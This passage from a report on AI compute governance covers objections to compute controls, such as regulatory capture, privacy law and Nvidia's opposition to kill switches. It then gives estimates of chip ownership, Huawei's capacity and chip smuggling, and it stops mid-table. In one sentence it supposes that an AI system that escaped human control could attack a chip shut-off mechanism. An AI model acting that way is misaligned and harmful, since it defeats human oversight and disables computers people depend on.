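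Spreading this authority among several parties doesn't entirely solve the problem. The multi-party lock on AI chips that Sastry and colleagues discuss resembles the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. It would stop one reckless developer from acting alone, but it would also give every party a veto over new technology. And to vote sensibly, the parties would need to learn details of the training run that the developer would rather keep secret.

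Supporters can reply that a world without controls also concentrates power, because a handful of unelected companies would decide when to build systems that may affect everyone. This reply is strongest if AI becomes very powerful. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the companies will have much less power, and the case for giving governments so much will be weaker.

### Rules that protect the leading companies

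Regulation can also entrench large companies. Suppose that showing compliance costs $1 million for each training run. That adds about 0.5% to the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP, but more than 50% to the cost of a run of 10^24 FLOP. A large company may be glad to pay if the rule keeps out smaller competitors. Sastry and colleagues therefore list regulatory capture, in which companies use the state's power for their own ends, among the risks of compute governance.

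Customer checks would create a conflict of interest, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop AI models. If a start-up has to declare a planned training run to its cloud provider, it may be telling a competitor how much it is investing and when its next model will be ready. Sending the declaration only to the regulator would reduce this problem, but the provider would still see how many chips the start-up was using.

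California's revenue test and the research-spending test in SB 27 both exempt small companies. A cap on the largest companies' research compute should help smaller competitors catch up. MIRI's halt would make it harder for them to catch up, because companies could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a better one to compete with them.

### Karpf on who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects to letting AI companies write the rules. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on common rules, and that the United States coordinate with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks these could all be good ideas, but he argues that they all benefit Anthropic, which would be free to revise them when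 they got in its way. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff do, the money will probably come from funders who have also invested heavily in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

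The pay gap may matter less than legal authority. Bank supervisors also earn less than many bankers and sometimes go to work for banks, but a bank can't send them away. A company that invites an evaluator in can end that access after an unwelcome report. Karpf's criticism therefore applies mainly to voluntary schemes, and a law could address part of it by guaranteeing access and having a public body pay the evaluators.

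The critics also disagree with one another. Howard worries about what governments would do with more power over AI, whereas Karpf wants the government to enforce rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. A safeguard that satisfies one of them can easily worsen the problem that concerns the other.

### Researchers, start-ups and poorer countries

Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, defend the freedom to experiment without asking for permission. They argue that governments should punish harmful conduct, which is mostly illegal already, rather than restrict the tools. Nobody in the United States needed a licence to experiment with a printing press or a personal computer, and inventors found uses for them that no regulator could have foreseen. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom is a large part of why digital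 technology has contributed so much to economic growth, and they cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up a tenth of American output.

Barkley and Chinault warn that thresholds could make it illegal for universities, start-ups or independent researchers to train advanced models without government approval. This overstates current laws, which require reports and safety plans from a few very large developers but don't require anyone to get a license. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They concede that its thresholds covered only the largest developers, but argue that it would have set a precedent for lower thresholds. The warning is quite accurate for MIRI's proposed treaty, under which a university group would need approval for a training run that costs $19,000.

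A regulator who required developers to keep control of their models would in effect prohibit open release, even of legally trained models, since nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Researchers who study models' internal workings depend on open releases because companies rarely let outsiders examine their best models that closely.

Poorer countries fear that the rules will make a temporary disadvantage permanent. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that developing countries worry about being left behind and want to share computing resources. The United Nations' AI Advisory Body has supported "federated access" to compute for this reason. In France, a rich ally of the United States, the AI Commission also objected, saying that Biden's executive order would help reinforce American dominance by slowing the development of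 AI elsewhere.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework partly supports this complaint. It would have let 18 allies import advanced American chips fairly freely, while limiting how many most other countries could buy. A worldwide training ban would formally treat countries equally, but the United States and China would still have the most capable models when it began. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division between five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, and promised the others help with peaceful nuclear energy in return. A compute treaty would probably need to offer something comparable.

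### Searches of cloud customers' data

The US Constitution limits what the government can make a cloud provider find out about its customers. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but it generally doesn't apply when a private company searches on its own initiative. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines when a cloud provider that checks its customers would count as an agent of the government.

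The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report any that they find, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was therefore not acting for the government when it scanned its users' files. The draft American cloud rule of 2024 similarly required providers to report dangerous training only if they knew about it. If a law ordered providers to inspect training data, they could no longer easily claim to do so for their own reasons, and the Fourth Amendment might apply.

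A court would then ask whether the customer could reasonably expect privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing it, so the provider can't read it. Lu thinks customers who use such protection have a good claim to privacy, although the courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud. Customers have a much weaker claim to privacy over how many chips they used and for how long, because the provider needs this information to run its business and bill them.

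Lu draws a similar distinction from the First Amendment, which can protect people from being made to speak but lets the government require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. The date and size of a training run should qualify. But the 2024 draft would have required providers to report based on judgements, such as whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, and that requirement would be harder to defend in court.

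Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because it would make the company express a view on privacy that it rejects. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help getting into the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino attack. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never resolved the dispute. This free-speech claim seems weaker than the privacy one, since courts often distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function.

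Egan and Heim's proposed scheme mostly stays within these limits, because it requires no access to code or data. They also warned that stronger demands would provoke a backlash from industry.

Monitoring each query to a model affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring each training run, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. A training run belongs to one company, but a deployed model may answer millions of people's questions about their health, work or politics. Regulators will still be tempted to monitor use, because capabilities increasingly depend on how people use a model after training.

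### Free speech and the limits of agencies

Developers could also sue. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider which AI rules would survive such lawsuits. Scher also led the work on MIRI's treaty, so he has a clear interest in finding that strict rules are lawful. They conclude that the First Amendment does not cover hardware and probably doesn't cover a model's parameters, but probably does protect training algorithms. The main precedent for protecting code is Daniel Bernstein's challenge to export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. He won in a federal appeals court in 1999, but the court later withdrew its ruling, so the question is still open.

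On this view, limits on chips are easier to defend than limits on research, and MIRI's treaty contains both. If the government made some AI research secret or banned its publication, judges would treat this as a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is difficult when the danger comes from a system that nobody has built yet. Mark and Scher think that requiring approval to release a model is easier to justify, provided the developer gets a fair procedure.

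Regulators also need authority from Congress. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency can't rely on vague language in an old law to make decisions of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve or refuse AI models. A compute cap for the whole industry would very likely raise the same problem. Mark and Scher also worry that the normal rulemaking process is too slow for AI.

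None of this makes compute controls unconstitutional in general. A requirement to report the size of large training runs looks lawful, and so does a licensing requirement that Congress has clearly authorised. Decryption and bans on research raise the serious legal problems.

### The right to compute

Some states have begun to write the objection into law. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to restrictions on basic rights.

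The act defines computational resources broadly enough to include sensors, software, networks and even analogue devices. Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. It doesn't mention catastrophic risks from AI, but the list is not exhaustive, and a court would surely accept preventing mass deaths as a compelling interest. The state would still have to show that its rule was necessary and narrow. A safety requirement for runs above 10^26 FLOP might pass that test, but a register of every 16-chip cluster would be much less likely to.

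The bill originally required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Legislators replaced that requirement with a duty to write a risk management policy, so the final law requires less protection against a malfunctioning system than its sponsor first proposed.

When Barkley and Chinault surveyed these bills during the 2026 legislative session, only Montana's had become law. They also listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire. New Hampshire's was sent for further study and did not pass (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). A committee of the Ohio House approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bill will lapse if it does not become law by the end of the year.

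Many of these bills resemble a template from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) traces Montana's act to an earlier state law that protected cryptocurrency mining. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that the bills would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as large companies rush to build data centres.

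The Montana act would do little to stop the main proposals for compute control. It applies only to state and local government and expressly leaves federal law unchanged, so Congress could still impose a national cap. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later Montana legislature could also pass a restriction. The act would most likely constrain towns, counties and state agencies that want their own rules. A constitutional amendment would give individuals stronger protection, but the New Hampshire House rejected one.

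### Nvidia and remote shut-off

A cloud company can already disconnect a customer, but limits are harder to enforce on a cluster whose owner runs it privately or has taken it abroad. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed their digital licence. They consider the idea speculative and would use it, if at all, only where the potential harm is extremely high. Criminals, or an AI system that had escaped human control, could attack the mechanism to disable computers that people depend on.

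Nvidia strongly opposes such features. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will try to find. Phone owners can choose to have software that finds or wipes a lost phone, he wrote, but a switch in the hardware would be outside the owner's control. He compared such a switch to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have held the keys to. The government gave up on it after researchers found flaws and customers didn't want it.

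Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. China provided about $17 billion of its revenue, or 13%, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Foreign customers would have good reason to avoid a chip that Washington could turn off. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported chips to report their location, which is much milder than allowing them to be disabled. Nvidia later developed optional software that can help customers check where their chips are.

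The company's interest doesn't make its security argument wrong. At October's rental price, renting the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents would cost about $1.3 billion a day, so an attacker who disabled even a tenth of them would do enormous damage. Expiring licences also create a risk without any attacker, since a technical fault at the office that renews them could stop the chips. But Reber's argument is much weaker against location checks or a cloud provider's ordinary power to close an account. Opponents and supporters of "chip security" often treat different features as the same.

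### Which safeguards would help

Sastry and colleagues propose several guardrails, the most important of which is to exempt small-scale computing. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so exempting all other chips protects almost everyone who owns a computer. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP also protects nearly all academic researchers, but 10^24 would be too low to do so, because some universities could reach it on their own machines.

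A government that promised not to lower its compute threshold below a certain level would have to accept that the controls will miss a growing number of dangerous models as algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues accept this, but MIRI does not, because it believes missing one model could be fatal. No exemption can satisfy both MIRI and the defenders of a right to compute.

Regulators could better protect cloud customers' privacy by collecting less data. If they receive only the customer's identity, the number and type of chips and the hours of use, they learn little about anyone's work, and most of the objections about searches no longer apply. Lu recommends this approach but notes that it would make dangerous projects harder for regulators to find. The remaining data would still be valuable to spies and competitors, so few officials should be able to see it.

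Sastry and colleagues want to restrain the state through statutory rules on what regulators may demand and from whom, along with public consultation, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and judicial review. These protections are sensible and familiar in a democracy, but they take time, and a threshold may no longer apply by the time a long court case about it ends. They also depend on judges who can rule against the government, and an international agreement would give similar powers to governments whose courts cannot rule against them.

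Sastry and colleagues propose that regulators review every control at least once a year. An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard, since a control would then end unless legislators voted to keep it. Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, renewed those powers repeatedly and finally let them lapse in 2020. The powers lasted much longer than critics wanted, but the expiry dates forced several public debates. An expiry date would be risky for a cap on research compute, though, because of the hardware overhang.

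Another option is to require several officials to agree before anyone loses access to compute. This reverses the lock described earlier, under which every party had to agree before a run could start. Suppose five officials hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure. If any one official could cut off a cluster alone, the chance of abuse would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If three had to agree, it would be 0.9%. If each official had a 90% chance of recognising a real emergency, at least three would agree 99% of the time.

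These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one president or governor could dismiss all five, the extra keys would add very little protection. The officials should answer to different institutions, such as a court, the legislature and a regulator. This would reduce the political danger of a shut-off power, but an attacker could still exploit a security flaw in the chip without any keys. For now, it seems better to rely on cloud providers' existing controls than to build new ones into hardware.

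The guardrails do less to limit the influence of large companies. Exempting small developers keeps their costs down, but the regulated companies will still have more money and expertise than the regulator. Addressing Karpf's criticism would also require evaluators who have a legal right of access and whose salaries don't depend on the industry, which the list leaves out.

Poorer countries would gain least from fair procedures and limits on data collection, because these don't give them chips or a say in where the threshold should be. Governments could offer them subsidised compute, which would help with medical research or with adapting existing models to local languages. But under a strict treaty they would still depend on foreign companies for the most capable models.

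## How concentrated AI computing power is

People on most sides of this debate assume that a few companies hold the chips that matter. The evidence largely supports this, though some stages of the supply chain are far more concentrated than others, and most figures for the later stages are estimates.

| Stage | Who dominates | Share | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2026 | Known, as nobody else sells them |
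| Fabrication of chips below 10 nanometres | Taiwan, nearly all TSMC | 92% of capacity | 2019 | Industry estimate |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | 2026 | Approximate |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google | Most, then about 20% | End of 2025 | Estimated from revenue |
| Ownership of chips | Five American companies | 71% | End of 2025 | Estimated from revenue and spending |
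| Location of large clusters | United States, then China | 75%, then 15% | March 2025 | Count of a 10–20% sample |

### From lithography machines to finished chips

ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older ones. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC can mass-produce chips with about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

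TSMC's share is probably even higher for AI chips than for advanced chips in general, because it makes the main chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has depended on TSMC too. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found silicon made by TSMC.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The 910C contained memory from both Korean companies. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, made too little HBM at the start of 2026 to supply even a few hundred thousand Ascend chips.

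Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, but Google's TPUs provided about a fifth at the end of 2025, or almost 4 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest. Nobody publishes a full count of these chips, so Epoch AI bases these figures mainly on the designers' reported revenue and estimates of average prices.

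### Who owns the chips

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that all Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, less than any one of the five. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

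These shares refer to a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, now a year out of date. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Epoch AI's estimate that more than 60 very large sites, finished or under construction, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the compute in use worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million by July. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would have raised 20 million to roughly 40 million by then, close to the implied total.

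Estimates of each company's share of computing power are less certain than estimates of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia regularly reports what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their total capital spending. For 2025, it attributed 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. It assigned all TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's own chips to Amazon.

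That leaves about 24% of the world's compute outside both the big five and China. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, has some of it. Epoch AI puts most of the rest in a category called "Other" and has no full breakdown of it. This is a serious gap for anyone designing a rule. The data also count chips before they are in use, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, and the chips may take months to start running in a data centre.

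A chip's owner is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a cluster owned by Anthropic's competitor SpaceX. A rule that applies to the large owners can therefore also cover the leading developers, if it requires owners to check how their customers use the chips.

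But most of the chips the rule would cover have little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the 20 million. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and other content, and the cloud companies rent chips to many kinds of businesses.

### Location and the size of clusters

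Nobody has a complete record of where AI chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The data came mostly from company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's records of notable models. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in this dataset and China about 15%. Companies owned around 80%, twice their share in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities had fallen below 20%.

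Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20% of the capacity that met their definition. Their data covered about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. They probably found a larger share of government systems, because governments publish more about them. With so small a sample, one additional cluster could noticeably change a country's share. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but they couldn't tell whether it really had.

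The comparison also depends on the type of arithmetic. The American systems had about five times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit operations, but nearly eight times (850,000 H100-equivalents against 110,000) when each chip was measured in its fastest format. The ratio is probably higher because some systems in China use chips without the faster 8-bit arithmetic. China's share is 15% in this dataset and 5% in Epoch AI's ownership data, partly because of this difference in arithmetic, and partly because the dates differ and hosting chips is different from owning them. The lower figure seems more reliable for ownership because Epoch AI began with total sales.

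Epoch AI also tracks individual sites in *AI data centers*, using satellite images and permits to estimate each site's power and, from that, its compute. In July 2026, only three of the 60 or so largest sites were in China. Together, the 60 or so sites have little more than a quarter of the world's compute, so they can't give reliable national shares either.

The size of the largest clusters is much better known. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware costs rose 1.9-fold and power demand doubled. The largest system in March 2025, Colossus 1 in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power. Its hardware cost about $7 billion.

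Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading site would reach a million H100-equivalents and a gigawatt of power by June 2027, at a cost of about $25 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had already passed both marks by November 2026, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and, according to Epoch AI's list, 1,246 megawatts. The next four sites on that list belong to Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, and each draws more than 600 megawatts. For 2030, Pilz and colleagues project that the leading site would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They doubt that one site could get that much power and expect companies to spread more of their training across several.

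Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months. The world's total compute has grown at nearly the same rate, so the largest site has kept a roughly constant share of around 2%.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Chinese companies disclose less about their clusters, so a detailed study of one site is especially useful. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power available for computing at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They bought high-resolution satellite images, counted and measured the cooling units, and calculated how much heat each building could remove. This works because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. They excluded one of the three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips.

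Four buildings remained, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be in use, judging by signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears in the images where fans were turning. Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei could have installed about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. They based this on estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and installation.

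Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Another Epoch AI listing puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, which would reduce Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Cottier and Bye think two others could match or slightly exceed it, but Colossus 2 is far larger under all of these estimates.

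Huawei also gets much less computing from each unit of electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the three working buildings, so each H100-equivalent uses about 2.1 kilowatts, compared with between 0.8 and 1.1 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a fifth AI building should be ready.

But Horinger is easily large enough for the training runs that existing laws cover. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, or in 72 days if Huawei's less mature software halved the utilisation. China's disadvantage matters a great deal in a race to build the most capable model, but much less for a treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of compute.

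### Huawei's chip output and its customers

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The median estimates are 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia, but Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the totals are 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of the estimates most favorable to Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025 is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000.

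The main constraint is memory. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) this year. If it then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production should grow quickly after that, but Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to become the bigger problem.

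Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of Epoch AI's estimate for this year's production of that chip, so the order may take a while to fill.

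DeepSeek intends to use those chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training as long as they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were about as fast as the 910C, the cluster had the computing power of about 38,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks at the usual 40% utilisation.

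### How many owners a rule would have to bind

At the end of 2025, there were 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power. Google had 25% of the total, and four other large companies shared 46%. Dividing that 46% in proportion to their purchases from Nvidia gives Microsoft about 19% and Meta 12%. Amazon's own chips may put it ahead of Meta, but that would hardly change the combined share of the top three. Regulators could therefore cover 50% of the total with a rule that applied to only three owners.

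The number needed for 80% or 95% depends on how the remaining 29% is distributed, which nobody has published in full. As a rough model, suppose that the sixth-largest owner has s per cent of the world total and that each owner after it is smaller than the one before by the same proportion. To cover a further x per cent of world compute, the rule must bind n more owners:

n = ln(1 − x/29) ÷ ln(1 − s/29)

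SpaceX was probably the sixth-largest owner. The 200,000 chips in Colossus 1 alone made up 1% of the world total, so a reasonable range for SpaceX's share is 1% to 3%. Reaching 80% of the world total would then take 4 to 11 owners beyond the five largest, and reaching 95% would take 17 to 51.

| Share covered | Owners bound | H100-equivalents outside | Runs of 10^25 FLOP that these could do at once |
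|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 10 million | 3,400 |
| 80% | 9–16 | 4 million | 1,400 |
| 95% | 22–56 | 1 million | 340 |

The last column assumes that each run takes 2,900 H100s for 100 days. Even if the rule covered 95% of the world's compute, the remaining 5% could train 340 models at the European threshold at the same time, or 34 at the American one. The rule would have to cover more than 99.98% of the total to leave fewer than 2,900 chips outside it. A rule that didn't apply in China could not reach 95%, because Chinese companies own slightly more than 5%.

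The remaining chips are less dangerous than these numbers suggest, because they don't all belong to one organisation. An owner with 500 H100s would need about 19 months for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A million chips divided into clusters of that size would worry a regulator much less than a million held by 50 companies. The share of chips covered doesn't show how the rest are divided.

Regulators would do better to set a minimum cluster size and regulate every owner above it. In the same rough model, only about 50 to 130 owners worldwide have at least 2,900 H100-equivalents. Real markets often have more medium-sized firms than a model like this predicts, so the true number could be several hundred. It can't be much above 2,000, because there are only 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the big five. Financial regulators already supervise thousands of banks, so a register on that scale looks feasible.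 A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would make this much harder, because 290 chips are enough to reach it.

A minimum size would also have to apply to rented chips, or a developer could rent 2,900 of them. And it would have to apply to the combined size of all the clusters a company owns, because training can take place at several sites.

### Whether concentration is rising

Ownership became more concentrated during 2024 and 2025, when the five largest companies' share rose by eight percentage points. This may have begun to change. Nvidia said that in the quarter to January 2026 its sales grew faster among other customers than among these five. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimate of their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to 53%, from over 55% for the year as a whole. But these figures exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, so the five companies' share of all new compute may not have fallen.

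As companies design their own AI chips, Nvidia's position weakens more than that of the large owners of computing power. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. The operators' total spending rose 87% in a year, to $181.5 billion. Part of the drop in Nvidia's share may reflect more spending on buildings and power rather than a switch to other chips. A switch would affect a regulator less if it dealt with the owners than if it relied on Nvidia to report sales, because those sales would cover a shrinking part of the market.

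TPU sales could still spread ownership a little. Anthropic reportedly planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 instead of renting all its compute. That would shift some compute away from the cloud companies, though only to another company that regulators already know.

New cloud companies and governments are also adding large clusters. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* lists up to 600,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, and 260,000 Nvidia chips for a South Korean national programme. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, these would total 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026. The projects are announced or partly installed, and may take years to finish. The same list includes 200,000 chips that Nscale, a new British cloud company, has committed to Microsoft, so the clusters' users will be less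 diverse than their operators.

Chinese chip production has so far done little to spread ownership of AI computing power, and China's share of the world total has fallen. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese memory and chip manufacturers catch up.

Use of AI computing power may be getting more concentrated even if ownership is not. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, according to a separate analysis by You, and Anthropic's is growing even faster. Part of that money pays for higher rental prices, but if the pattern continues, the leading developers will use a larger share of the world's chips.

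For a rule with a fixed threshold, though, the amount of compute the rule doesn't cover matters more than anyone's share of the total. If the rule keeps covering 95% of the world's stock and that stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the uncovered part will grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 3.3 million in a year. If training also becomes three times as efficient over that year, the uncovered chips will be able to train about ten times as many models of a given capability.

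## Whether prohibited training could be hidden

A register of large clusters is only useful if developers can't get enough chips outside it. A developer who wanted to train a prohibited model could buy smuggled chips, rent chips through intermediaries or in another country, divide the work among many small sites, or use a data centre that a government keeps secret. The developer could also avoid most of the training by copying or stealing somebody else's model.

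Developers have had little reason to hide a training run so far, because existing laws mostly require reports. The best evidence on evasion comes from American export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. These controls serve a different purpose from safety rules, but anyone hiding chips from a safety regulator would probably use similar methods.

### The record on chip smuggling

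On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips into China. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, writes that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to smuggling. One of the accused co-founded the server manufacturer Super Micro and was already awaiting trial on earlier charges. The indictment doesn't accuse Nvidia of taking part. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the Senate that diversion was hard to control because the chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

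A smuggling scheme allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inspectors therefore have to check that each chip works and matches the register, which takes much longer than counting servers. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025, and adds that the agency responsible for stopping it has very little money by comparison.

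Court cases show only the smugglers who got caught. The main sources for the total amount of smuggling are *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) and SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). SemiAnalysis gave its estimate in gigawatts, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts at up to 1.5 million chips.

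| Number of chips | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find in late 2025 | Nvidia's audit of a customer that had imported at least 136,000 |
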